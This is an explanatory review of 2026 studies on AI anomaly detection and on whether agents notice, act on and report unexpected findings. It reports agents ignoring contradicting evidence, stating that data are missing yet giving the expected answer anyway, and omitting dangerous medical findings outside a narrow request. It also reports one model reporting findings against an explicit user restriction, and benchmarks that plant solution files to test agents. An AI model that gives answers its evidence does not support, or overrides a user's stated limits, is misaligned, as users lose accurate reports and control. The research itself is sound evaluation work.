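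Some errors come from looking at the whole image at once. Chen, Huang and colleagues built a system that makes a first judgement, zooms in on suspicious areas, and then reconsiders. In one example, a close view of a screw revealed a defect on its shank that the model had missed. In another, the model withdrew a false alarm after comparing a suspicious piece of fruit with the normal image. Zooming raised the defect-detection accuracy of their base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 73.1 to 78.9 percent, but on the VisA dataset accuracy fell slightly, from 82.4 to 80.8 percent.

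### Machine sounds

General models have done much worse with sound. *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five audio models could label a new recording of a machine as normal or faulty after being given labelled recordings of the same type of machine. With five labelled examples, the models scored between 43.3 and 55.3 percent, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.0. None of the five did clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

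The models could process sound and learn from examples. The strongest, Qwen3-Omni, scored 98.7 percent on a task in which different percussion sounds stood for addition, subtraction or multiplication. But those sounds were easy to tell apart, while the sounds of normal and faulty machines come from the same source and are much alike. Chen, Lin and colleagues suspect that the models' internal representations of sound are too coarse to preserve the difference. If so, the difference is lost inside the model, and a better prompt would not recover it.

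Dedicated sound detectors also struggle. *Few-Shot Adaptation for Anomalous Sound Detection at Low False-Positive Rate* (2026) reports that false alarms are a common obstacle to using them in factories. It proposes starting with a detector trained only on normal sounds and adapting it with examples from the first real fault. This raised the detector's score from 23.0 to 64.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Both studies used labelled fault recordings, but their data differed, so their scores are not comparable.

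### Satellite and air-conditioning sensors

Liu and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, on simulated satellite data with three kinds of sensor fault: freezing at one value, reading too high or low by a constant amount, and drifting gradually. They used two methods. In the direct method, the model read a window of numbers and picked out the anomalous ones. In the prediction method, the model forecast the next readings, and separate software compared the forecast with the actual readings.

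For a drifting sensor viewed on its own, Qwen3 had an F1 score of 0.35 with the direct method and 0.97 with the prediction method, where 1 is perfect. GCAD, a dedicated detector, scored 0.70. Qwen3 could apparently predict well enough how the readings should continue, but with the direct method it could not use that ability to identify which ones were wrong.

The models did badly when the data covered many sensors. Their best average F1 score was 0.57, while GCAD scored above 0.9. Half of the test readings were anomalous, so a program that flagged every reading would have scored 0.67. Liu and colleagues found that the models mistook ordinary fluctuations in other sensors for faults, a difficulty nuclear operators also face when they monitor a plant against a noisy background. GCAD used only 15 seconds of data at a time, so the short windows do not fully explain the gap. But unlike the language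 models, GCAD had trained on normal data from the satellite. However, one of the three dedicated detectors in the study averaged only 0.47 across all the tasks.

The researchers also tried Qwen3, with the prediction method, on records of a gyroscope fault that damaged a satellite in July 2022. It raised an alarm promptly when the fault began, but it had raised two false alarms, totalling 56 seconds, in the 1,000 seconds before. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt eliminated the false alarms. Adding the most similar stretch of past normal data produced a false alarm lasting more than four minutes. These differences could be due to chance, since the test covered only one incident.

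False alarms were a larger problem in the air-conditioning test. Lee and colleagues gave models the previous day's data and asked whether the latest hour was anomalous. When given statistics, GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, caught 99 percent of the anomalous hours, but only 73 percent of its alarms were correct. Roughly seven in ten hours were anomalous, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well, and the model must have flagged nearly all of the normal hours too.

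### The Tennessee Eastman chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used to compare fault detectors since the 1990s. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists its main units as a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper. Because these units affect one another, a fault in one can show up in the readings from several of them.

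In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models numerical summaries of 150 runs of the plant, with 52 variables in each. The models had to decide whether each run was normal or showed one of five faults described in the prompt, so they had to both detect and identify faults. Guessing would score about 17 percent. Kim compared the models with a fairly simple statistical classifier trained for the task on 300 labelled runs.

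Working alone, the language models averaged 64.7 percent and the classifier scored 83.3 percent. The models' scores varied widely. Kim's counts imply that Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 53 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 77 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 83 percent, level with the classifier. A general model could therefore match a dedicated program on this task without training on the plant's data. But engineers could have built a better classifier. Kim chose this one partly because it made enough errors to be worth combining with a language model.

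The classifier also had a serious false alarm problem that its overall score did not show. It labelled 14 of the 25 normal runs as faults, while the language models often judged those runs correctly. Neither source was better on every case, and choosing the correct one whenever they disagreed would have given 92.8 percent accuracy.

### Why a model with a detector is a different test subject

Kim then gave each language model the classifier's answer along with the data. Average accuracy rose from 64.7 to 77.4 percent, still below what the classifier achieved alone. The main problem was that models often failed to adopt the classifier's correct answers. Of the 295 cases where the classifier was right and the model had at first been wrong, the model still gave a wrong answer in 140. Models made the opposite error, dropping a correct answer after the classifier gave a wrong one, in 15 of 99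 cases.

Models differed sharply in how they used the advice. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 15 of the classifier's correct corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58, but it also abandoned most of its own correct answers when the classifier was wrong. Reminding the models that both sources could be mistaken did not raise their average accuracy. Also showing them their own earlier answers made them less likely to change those answers, and accuracy fell to 72.2 percent. The prompt had told the models that the classifier's answer was not physical evidence, which may have made them more likely to discount it.

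These results reflect judgement more than perception. A model that reads raw values has to find the signal itself, whereas an agent that calls a detector has to decide whether to run it, whether to believe it, and what to do when it conflicts with other evidence. If the detector misses the drift in the tank, the agent may have no reason to look further, so the miss is weak evidence about the model. If the detector flags the drift and the agent dismisses the alarm, the agent has misjudged a signal it was clearly shown.

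The boundary between the two is not always obvious. Qwen3's score on the drifting satellite sensor rose from 0.35 to 0.97 because software did the subtraction. *S2S-FDD* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program distinguishes healthy from faulty data. The language model then works from written observations and requests the underlying table only if those are not enough. An agent that can run code could also write its own cumulative-sum test in a few lines, if it thought to do so. Researchers therefore need to report which tools were available, whether the agent used them, and separate scores for the model, the detector and the combination.

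None of these studies gave a model and experienced operators the same data, and there may be no published study that has. The expert group in *MMAD* comes closest, but it consisted of three researchers looking at pictures of products. Ulrich and colleagues put three licensed nuclear crews in a control room simulator with a dedicated detector, but the crews used the detector and commented on it rather than being tested against it. Operators normally have alarms and trend displays, so a language model that reads a bare table of numbers is doing a different job from theirs. A fair test would give the model and the operators the same readings over the same period, and give the detector to both or to neither.

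## Do AI agents act on unexpected things they come across?

The models in the image, sound and sensor tests were told to look for faults. An agent usually has another task, such as fixing a bug or identifying a chemical, and comes across anything odd while doing it. In experiments published in 2026, agents often did nothing about unexpected information in their tool results. The reasons are harder to establish. Some agents never mentioned the information, some mentioned it and carried on, and some reported that evidence was missing but gave the expected answer anyway.

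### Planting the answer to the task

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would act on an unexpected find that was clearly worth investigating, the complete solution to their task. They call this method solution injection and applied it to three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), they placed a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents run errands through simulated apps such as email and payments, the researchers added a command to the help text, with the explanation that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

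The researchers measured discovery and interaction separately. Discovery means that the agent ran a command whose output contained the file's name or the description of the solution command. Interaction means that the agent ran a command that referred to the solution, for example to open the file. Each agent attempted each task ten times, and the researchers estimated the chance that discovery or interaction would happen at least once in k attempts:

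discovery@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)]

interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, d is the number with a discovery, i is the number with an interaction, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all lack the event. In an invented example, the solution appears in 8 of 10 attempts and the agent uses it in 4. Discovery@1 is then 0.8 and interaction@1 is 0.4. Interaction@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 0.83. For an agent that does a job only once, the relevant value is k = 1.

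| Benchmark | Discovery@1 | Interaction@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

"Discovery" in this sense shows only that the sign was available to the agent. A file name may be one of many in a directory listing. The AppWorld instructions also told agents to run the help command before starting, so nearly all of them would see the description. Interaction is closer to investigation, but the count includes any command that named the solution, even one that deleted the file. Neither measure distinguishes between an agent that failed to perceive the solution and one that perceived it but failed to judge it significant.

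The gap between seeing a solution and using it varied widely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b received the description in 97.5 percent of its AppWorld runs but called the command in only 0.5 percent. GLM-4.7, another open model, used the solution in roughly 63 percent of the Terminal-Bench runs where it appeared, so the paper's general conclusion that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials is too strong for that case. Chance also played a large part. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5 percent of tasks, compared with 37.1 percent for a single attempt.

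The third model was a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. All three models date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from late 2026.

### What made agents more likely to investigate

Agents investigated more when they had fewer tools. Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file editor. On SWE-Bench, adding the editor cut gpt-oss's interaction rate from 17.4 to 11.3 percent in one scaffold and from 16.0 to 8.4 percent in another. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing right away instead of looking around first. But the editor also made the agents better at fixing bugs. In the second scaffold, gpt-oss fixed 5.8 percent of the bugs on the unmodified benchmark without the editor and 50.8 percent with it, so taking tools away would be a poor way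 to make an agent investigate more.

More reasoning before each action also helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss's interaction rate rose from 11 percent at low reasoning effort to 37 percent at high effort. It found more solutions, and the share of discovered solutions that it used rose from 18 to 46 percent. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any level of effort.

The wording of the prompt made a moderate difference. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss used the solution in 23 percent of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore the environment first raised this to 29 percent, and also telling it to be curious added one more point. The most effective prompt told it to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task, which raised the rate to 37 percent. The Terminal-Bench results in the table used this prompt, so in more than half of the runs in which gpt-oss came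 across the solution file, it failed to follow a direct instruction to examine it. This prompt also gave the best single-attempt success rate on the unmodified tasks, 44.5 percent compared with 40.0 percent for the basic prompt.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects. After training on AppWorld tasks, Command A Reasoning solved 44.2 percent of such tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5 percent after training on a broader range of terminal tasks, but it used the planted solution less often (3.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent). On SWE-Bench, by contrast, training on software bugs gave a higher interaction rate than training on terminal tasks.

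Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of training intended to make agents respond to surprises, such as removing files partway through a task and then restoring them. None raised the interaction rate. The researchers suspect that part of the problem is the usual training examples, in which tool results nearly always fit the agent's plan, so a model gets little practice responding to results that don't.

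### Did the agents decline to cheat?

An agent might see a file called solution.sh and leave it unopened because it concludes that opening it would be cheating. The experiment would count this as a lack of curiosity.

To look for deliberate refusals, Engländer and colleagues examined the runs in which an agent had discovered the solution but not used it. They used GLM-4.7, one of the models under test, to sort each run into one of five categories based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after the discovery. The results for gpt-oss were as follows.

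| How the agent's reasoning treated the solution | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned it | 50.0% | 78.3% | 96.8% |
| Mentioned it but made no plan to investigate | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Suspected a trap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preferred its own approach | 4.9% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Planned to investigate but did not | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The classification had no category for agents that thought using the solution was against the rules. GLM-4.7 would probably have classed such a run as a preference for the agent's own approach, a category that never exceeded 4.9 percent. Some refusals could also be among the runs in which the agent mentioned the solution but didn't explain why it moved on. In the one example that the researchers print, gpt-oss lists "solution" among the available apps, between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app, and then turns to the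 phone app. It seems more likely to have overlooked the solution than to have refused to use it.

Reasoning traces are limited evidence because models don't always write down what drove a choice. The file names provide a better test. When the researchers named the file README.md, gpt-oss interacted with it in 37.5 percent of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly as often as when it was named solution.sh. An agent avoiding leaked answers would have had no reason to avoid a file with an ordinary name. Higher reasoning effort also increased use of the solution, whereas an agent that objected to cheating might refuse more often after more thought.

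In another experiment, the researchers interrupted gpt-oss when it first discovered the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Its interaction rate rose from 37 to 53 percent. The message didn't explicitly permit it to use the solution, so inattention probably explains at least some of the cases where it had ignored the file. The rate reached 95 percent when the task instructions told the agent to find and run the file, but those instructions gave permission as well as drawing attention to the file.

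Deliberate refusal therefore seems to have been uncommon in these models, but it could be more common in others. For example, training a model not to exploit leaked answers would lower its interaction rate without changing what it noticed.

### What a planted fault would show

Honesty would not give an agent a reason to ignore a planted fault, as it might with a planted solution. A fault would also test a different judgement, because it may have nothing to do with the assigned task, whereas a planted solution helps with it. For example, an agent fixing a bug might find signs of a failing disk. It would have to recognise that the user would want to know, and even then it might not tell them.

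Engländer and colleagues deliberately made their solutions obvious, reasoning that an agent that misses them is unlikely to act on subtler information. Researchers could also test subtler faults, with signs as weak as the baby's slowly falling temperature, and include cases in which nothing is wrong.

Two newer benchmarks come closer to testing this. *DISCERN* (2026) uses scientific data with planted defects, and clean data to catch agents that wrongly reject valid results. It scores separately whether agents detect a problem, act on it appropriately and reflect any remaining limitations in their conclusions.

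*InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gave agents plausible but false results during a research task and recorded whether they immediately repeated the study. It also showed the models the false results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid. This control helps distinguish models that cannot recognise a false result from models that can when asked but do not question it while working. The paper concludes that giving agents more context does not guarantee better detection and may worsen it by encouraging them to favour a coherent story.

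### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

Agents can also ignore results they asked for. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (April 2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They reported that agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of traces and revised a belief after evidence contradicted it in only 26 percent. A trace is the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results during one run.

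These percentages come from a sample of just over 600 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled them, even though it was one of the models under test. It read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and marked passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments or final answers. On a second pass, it linked these passages, for example connecting a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. The researchers then searched this network for patterns. They counted evidence as ignored if no link led from it to anything later.

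The 68 percent figure is less damning than it sounds because it counts every run in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. An agent that used thirty results and ignored one redundant file listing would count. The rate was highest in routine workflows (82 percent) and lowest in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses (60 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, had a rate of 81 percent, compared with 35 percent for gpt-oss, but Claude also made more tool calls and so had more results to leave unused. The paper's figures for individual models are inconsistent, and it elsewhere gives Claude's rate as 88 percent.

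The labelling method probably inflated the figure too. Claude had instructions to omit a link when it was uncertain, and each missing link could make a piece of evidence look ignored. The windows would also have made it hard to link a result to its use more than 20 messages later. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 percent of Claude's labels. But they were apparently checking labels Claude had already produced, which is a weak test of how many links it had missed.

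It can be hard to judge whether an agent ignored a piece of evidence, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. An agent trying to identify a molecule obtained a list of 20 candidates that included the right one. The researchers count the list as ignored because the network has no link leading from it. But the agent soon wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on candidates with methyl ester groups. It then tested the wrong molecules, so it arguably used the list badly rather than ignoring it.

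The 26 percent figure has a different problem, which is that the other 74 percent includes runs in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. A more direct measure is how often an agent met a contradiction and neither revised its hypothesis nor considered an alternative. This happened in 23 percent of Claude's traces, 24 percent of GPT-4o's and 8 percent of gpt-oss's. Agents do persist with contradicted ideas, but less often than the headline figures suggest.

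Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds will not fix these problems. In their analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in task success, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. But their two scaffolds gave agents the same tools and differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions, so they did not test whether different tools would have changed the agents' behaviour. Their result therefore does not necessarily conflict with the large effect of the file editor on SWE-Bench.

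Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the study of traces, suggest a cause in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They argue that scientific papers leave out tacit laboratory knowledge, such as how to recognise a curve with the wrong shape, and rarely record failed experiments or abandoned hypotheses. Models trained on more of these papers would therefore not learn when to give up an idea. This is plausible, but they do not test it by training a model on the missing material.

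### Changing the evidence under an agent

A different explanation is that models know the expected answer too well. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this in October 2026 with much newer models. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells, or how common different types of cell are. Each question came with a dataset that supported the correct answer, and they prepared three edited versions of it:

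- **Null:** they shuffled and renamed entries without affecting the evidence.
- **Withdrawn:** they removed the evidence needed to decide the answer.
- **Reversed:** they changed the data to support one of the other options.

In one question, the agent had to identify the gene marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it was missing but chose PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". In the reversed version, they swapped the values for PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7, so that an agent relying on the data would choose PAX7.

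Zhang and Li combined the results into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
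|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Null edits changed the answers no more often than repeating a run did, so random variation does not explain the results. Haiku scored highest on evidence-grounded accuracy but was the least accurate on the original data. However, the ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only 18 questions.

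After the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents stated in 35 percent of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84 percent of those runs, they still chose the original answer. Much of this happened because the answer format forced them to pick an answer. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose it in 57 percent of runs where the evidence was withdrawn and never when the data were intact.

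Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code to test whether prior knowledge was competing with the data. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 percent. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they often failed to act on it when they recognised the genes and already had an answer. Hiding the names also removed other clues, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

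An agent is sometimes right to stick to prior knowledge. In one reversed dataset, the gene for rod opsin, a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be most active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". The researchers had moved the values, so the agent had noticed a real anomaly and explained it well, but its answer still counted as a failure. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also found that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than other reversals. The runs that never mentioned a conflict are more worrying, because a user would have no hint that the data disagreed with the answer.

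### Graders that reward the expected answer

A benchmark that scores only final answers can reward an agent for ignoring a change in the data. Zhang and Li compared runs that followed reversed evidence with runs that did not, and calculated the chance that the run following the evidence would score higher, counting a tie as half. A good scoring method would get close to 1, and one that favored neither kind of run would get 0.5. The benchmark's own method got 0.11 because it still used the original answer key.

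Language models acting as judges were no better, even though they could read the agent's analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10. The judges had also received the original answer, and nobody had told them that the data might have changed. When the researchers instructed them to give low scores to answers the agent's analysis did not support, Opus's score rose to 0.83 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.73.

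The agents' own reports revealed more than the standard scores. After a reversal, agents that followed the evidence said the data fully supported their answer in 84 percent of runs, compared with only 13 percent for agents that kept the original answer. Many of the agents that kept their answer had apparently noticed a problem with the evidence but did not act on it.

### Is curiosity the right word?

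Engländer and colleagues say that their agents lacked "environmental curiosity", which they define as recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. In November 2026, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argued in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* for a stricter use of the word "curiosity". Developers often say that an agent is exploring when they make its outputs more random, generate many attempts or search through several lines of reasoning. Amayuelas and colleagues say that these methods only change how outputs are drawn from a model that stays the same.

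They propose that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, use what it observes to improve those predictions, choose actions partly for what it expects to learn, and remember what it learned after the observations leave its context. An agent investigating a new material, for example, would hold competing hypotheses and run the experiment most likely to distinguish between them. In open-ended work, it would also have to choose what to investigate.

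The solution-injection results partly support the distinction. Changing how randomly gpt-oss chose its words had almost no effect on how often it investigated the solution. Repeated attempts made it much more likely that at least one would use it, but only because there were more chances, not because any single attempt was more likely to investigate.

Each new observation in a language model's context can improve its next prediction, so the model arguably learns during a task. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet their first two requirements, but say it does not by itself make an agent choose informative actions or preserve what it has learned. They also say that when the relevant processes are hidden inside a model, one should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the model lacks it. That is more cautious than their claim that current agents "do not explore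 curiously".

Of these requirements, retention seems unnecessary for catching weak anomalies, because a nurse who spots a sick baby has noticed something even if she forgets the case a week later. Prediction is more relevant, because the experts Klein and colleagues describe often became suspicious when events departed from their expectations. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest asking an agent to predict the result of an action, then comparing the prediction with what happens. Researchers could use the same method to check whether an agent had any expectation for an anomaly to violate.

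*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes an open-ended test in which twelve language models explored simulated worlds with altered physical laws. The models could move objects and build tools, but they had no research task and no hint that the laws were unusual. Only one model made any discoveries. A discovery required a complete law backed by experiments, so some of the other eleven may have noticed something odd without working out what it was.

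## Do AI models report problems outside the task they were given?

Noticing a problem is of little use if the agent leaves it out of its answer. In experiments from 2026, models often omitted a serious problem when the user had asked about something else. How often they did so depended heavily on the model and the wording of the request. It is harder to tell whether a model that left out the problem had overlooked it or had taken the request literally.

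### One case, two requests

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested the same 64 cases with two instructions. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, and the open one asked for all clinically significant findings. Each case was a short written description of medical images that combined one of eight descriptions of a nodule with one of eight dangerous findings elsewhere in the body. One of these findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a collapsed lung presses on the heart and can kill quickly.

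In June 2026, four models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every case when they received the open instruction. With the focused instruction, they reported it in between 8 and 53 percent of cases. Shin defines the gap for each case as

gap = R(open) − R(focused)

where R is 1 if the answer mentions the finding and 0 if it does not. The average includes only cases where R(open) is 1, so a model that cannot recognise a finding at all does not count as having suppressed it. In an invented example, a model reports the finding in 60 of 64 cases when asked openly, and in 15 of those 60 when asked about the nodule. Its gap is 45/60, or 0.75, and the other four cases drop out.

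The models generally did the task they were given. When Shin reran the focused cases, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88 percent of them but left out the dangerous finding in 80 percent. It would have scored well on an evaluation that covered only the nodule.

That rerun also suggests the first figures were somewhat too low. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had originally reported the finding in 8 and 9 percent of cases, but in the rerun they reported it in about 20 percent. The original judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. The later judges read all of it and may have caught warnings near the end. The models could also have changed in the three weeks between the runs.

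Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the answers and agreed closely with each other. Shin spot-checked their decisions, but no clinician did. Both judges were also among the models tested, but removing Haiku's judgements of its own answers changed no rate by more than five percentage points. A more serious limit is that the 64 cases contain only eight different dangerous findings. Allowing for this, Shin estimates that Haiku's true rate for cases of this kind could be from 33 to 73 percent.

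The gap was smaller in 36 written driving scenes. When asked only for the status of the vehicle ahead, the same four models mentioned a separate hazard in 58 to 97 percent of scenes. Shin attributes the smaller gap to these hazards, such as a child entering the road, being more conspicuous. Relevance to the task may also matter, since a child in the road affects what the car should do next, while air leaking into the abdomen, one of the findings in the nodule cases, has little to do with evaluating a nodule.

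### When the user forbids anything else

Shin also tried a stricter instruction, which told the models to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. The four models then omitted the dangerous finding in all 64 cases. In the driving scenes, they still mentioned the hazard 8 to 33 percent of the time.

Results under the strict instruction should be kept separate from those for ordinary focused requests. An ordinary request for a nodule work-up doesn't forbid reporting other findings, and a radiologist who saw a tension pneumothorax while preparing one would be expected to raise the alarm. The strict instruction rules that out, and the user may have a good reason, such as a different program handling the rest of the image. A score of zero under this instruction therefore reflects complete obedience to a restriction that may be unwise, and averaging it with scores from ordinary requests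 would make the model look less observant than it is.

### Counting ribs

The written cases stated each finding, so they didn't test whether the models could spot one in an image. To test this, Shin adapted the experiment in which Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla in a chest scan. Shin took 12 chest-related images from public sources and added a yellow star or a faint disc over one lung, making 48 test images. The models were given two instructions, one to count the pairs of ribs and one to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

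While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50 percent of the images and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54 percent. When given the other instruction, all four models reported it in 79 to 96 percent. The results for the disc were similar.

The second instruction warned the models that something artificial might be present, so it was not fully open-ended. To check whether they were guessing, Shin gave them 11 of the images with nothing added. No model claimed to see an added object while counting ribs. When asked to describe everything, Haiku raised no false alarms, GPT-4o mini raised one, Sonnet two and GPT-4o four. GPT-4o's false alarms make its 96 percent for the star less impressive, but all four models could tell altered images from clean ones, with a d′ between about 1.4 and 2.3.

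Shin later found that two of the images were duplicates, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Removing these left only eight distinct X-ray images. On those eight, GPT-4o still never reported the star while counting, but reported it 94 percent of the time when asked openly. The two Claude models' smaller gaps for the disc could then be due to chance.

Testing with a star also doesn't directly show whether models would report signs of disease. In a pilot with unaltered chest X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open-ended question but left it out when asked to count ribs. The judges disagreed too often about such findings for Shin to calculate a reliable rate.

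### Differences between model families

Shin repeated the nodule test on 24 of the written cases with three more capable models. The table shows how often each of the seven models reported the dangerous finding. The range for Claude Opus 4.8 covers its results under both instructions.

| Model | Cases | Asked for a nodule work-up | Told to report only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 8% | 0% |
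| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 0% (9 usable cases) | 0% (21 usable cases) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 83–96% | 83–96% |

Which company made a model predicted its result better than the model's size did. GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version, and Haiku did about as well as the larger Sonnet.

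GPT-5's result of zero for the ordinary request is uncertain because the model often used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer, leaving only nine cases to compare. A model that reported the finding a quarter of the time would still omit it in all nine cases about one time in 13.

Opus 4.8 behaved differently. In one answer, it introduced the extra finding as something it "can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then forbade it to mention any other finding or safety warning and told it that such mentions would count as failures, but it still reported the finding in 96 percent of cases. Shin suggests that developers weight following instructions and reporting dangers differently in training, but only the developers could check this.

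### Overlooked or left out?

Shin argues that instructions cause the models' blindness, so the fact that the models were following instructions isn't a competing explanation. Shin compares them to people who miss the gorilla, who are also following instructions and whose assigned task narrows what they attend to. Shin also cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma.

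The comparison with people overlooks an important difference in how the radiologists and the model were tested. Most of the radiologists who marked nodules for Williams and colleagues did not report the breast tumour even when asked about it directly, which is good evidence that they had not noticed it. Shin gave the model the open instruction in a separate run. This shows that the model could report the finding, but it doesn't show whether the model had noticed it during the nodule work-up.

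Selective reporting seems the more likely explanation for the written cases. The finding appeared in plain words in a short text, and Opus 4.8 described a conflict between the request and the danger. Another of Shin's experiments supports this explanation. When the prompt asked a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. With three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku reported the finding in 88 percent of cases. The extra questions were all about the nodule, so they gave Haiku no new reason to look elsewhere, but a longer answer had more room for a warning. The OpenAI models, however, never reported the finding, regardless of the number of questions.

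The image results are harder to interpret because the models missed some of the stars and discs even when asked openly. A model that didn't mention the star while counting ribs might have failed to detect it, or might have detected it and not reported it.

Asking the model afterwards if it had noticed anything else would not show what it noticed the first time, because the case would still be in its context and it could look again. Its reasoning trace would be more informative. If GPT-5's trace mentioned the pneumothorax and its answer did not, the model must have noticed the finding and left it out. A trace that didn't mention the pneumothorax would be weaker evidence that the model missed it, because traces are incomplete.

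An unreported problem in an image puts the patient in the same danger whether the model missed it or detected it and left it out. A better instruction may be enough to fix the omission, but a model that missed the problem may need a different way of examining the image.

### A second model as reviewer

Shin tested one remedy on the 24 cases. GPT-4o mini wrote the nodule reports and left out the dangerous finding in every one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and had to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases.

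This result is encouraging but not surprising, because Sonnet had already reported nearly all such findings when asked an open-ended question, and the reviewer had much the same task with a report attached. The result mainly confirms that someone has to ask the broader question. A reviewer that saw only the finished report, without the original description, could not have found the omission.

To measure false alarms, Shin also gave the reviewer 24 matching cases with no dangerous finding. It raised a false alert in three of them, or 12 percent. In one, it disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and in the other two it flagged the report for leaving out reassuring statements. It did not invent an emergency in any of the three.

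Even a false-alert rate of 12 percent could be a burden where dangerous omissions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reports omit a dangerous finding. A reviewer with these rates would catch all 10 but also raise about 120 false alerts, so roughly one alert in 13 would be real. If most of the false alerts were minor quibbles, a radiologist could dismiss them quickly, but might also start dismissing real ones out of habit.

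### Hidden problems in data tasks

A better working routine might reduce an agent's omissions without a separate reviewer. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* with DiscRun-Bench, ten families of tasks in which an agent turns raw files into data ready for analysis. The files contain hidden problems, such as unconverted units or gaps in coverage. Each family has a plain version, which doesn't mention any problem, and two or three others, most of which hint at one.

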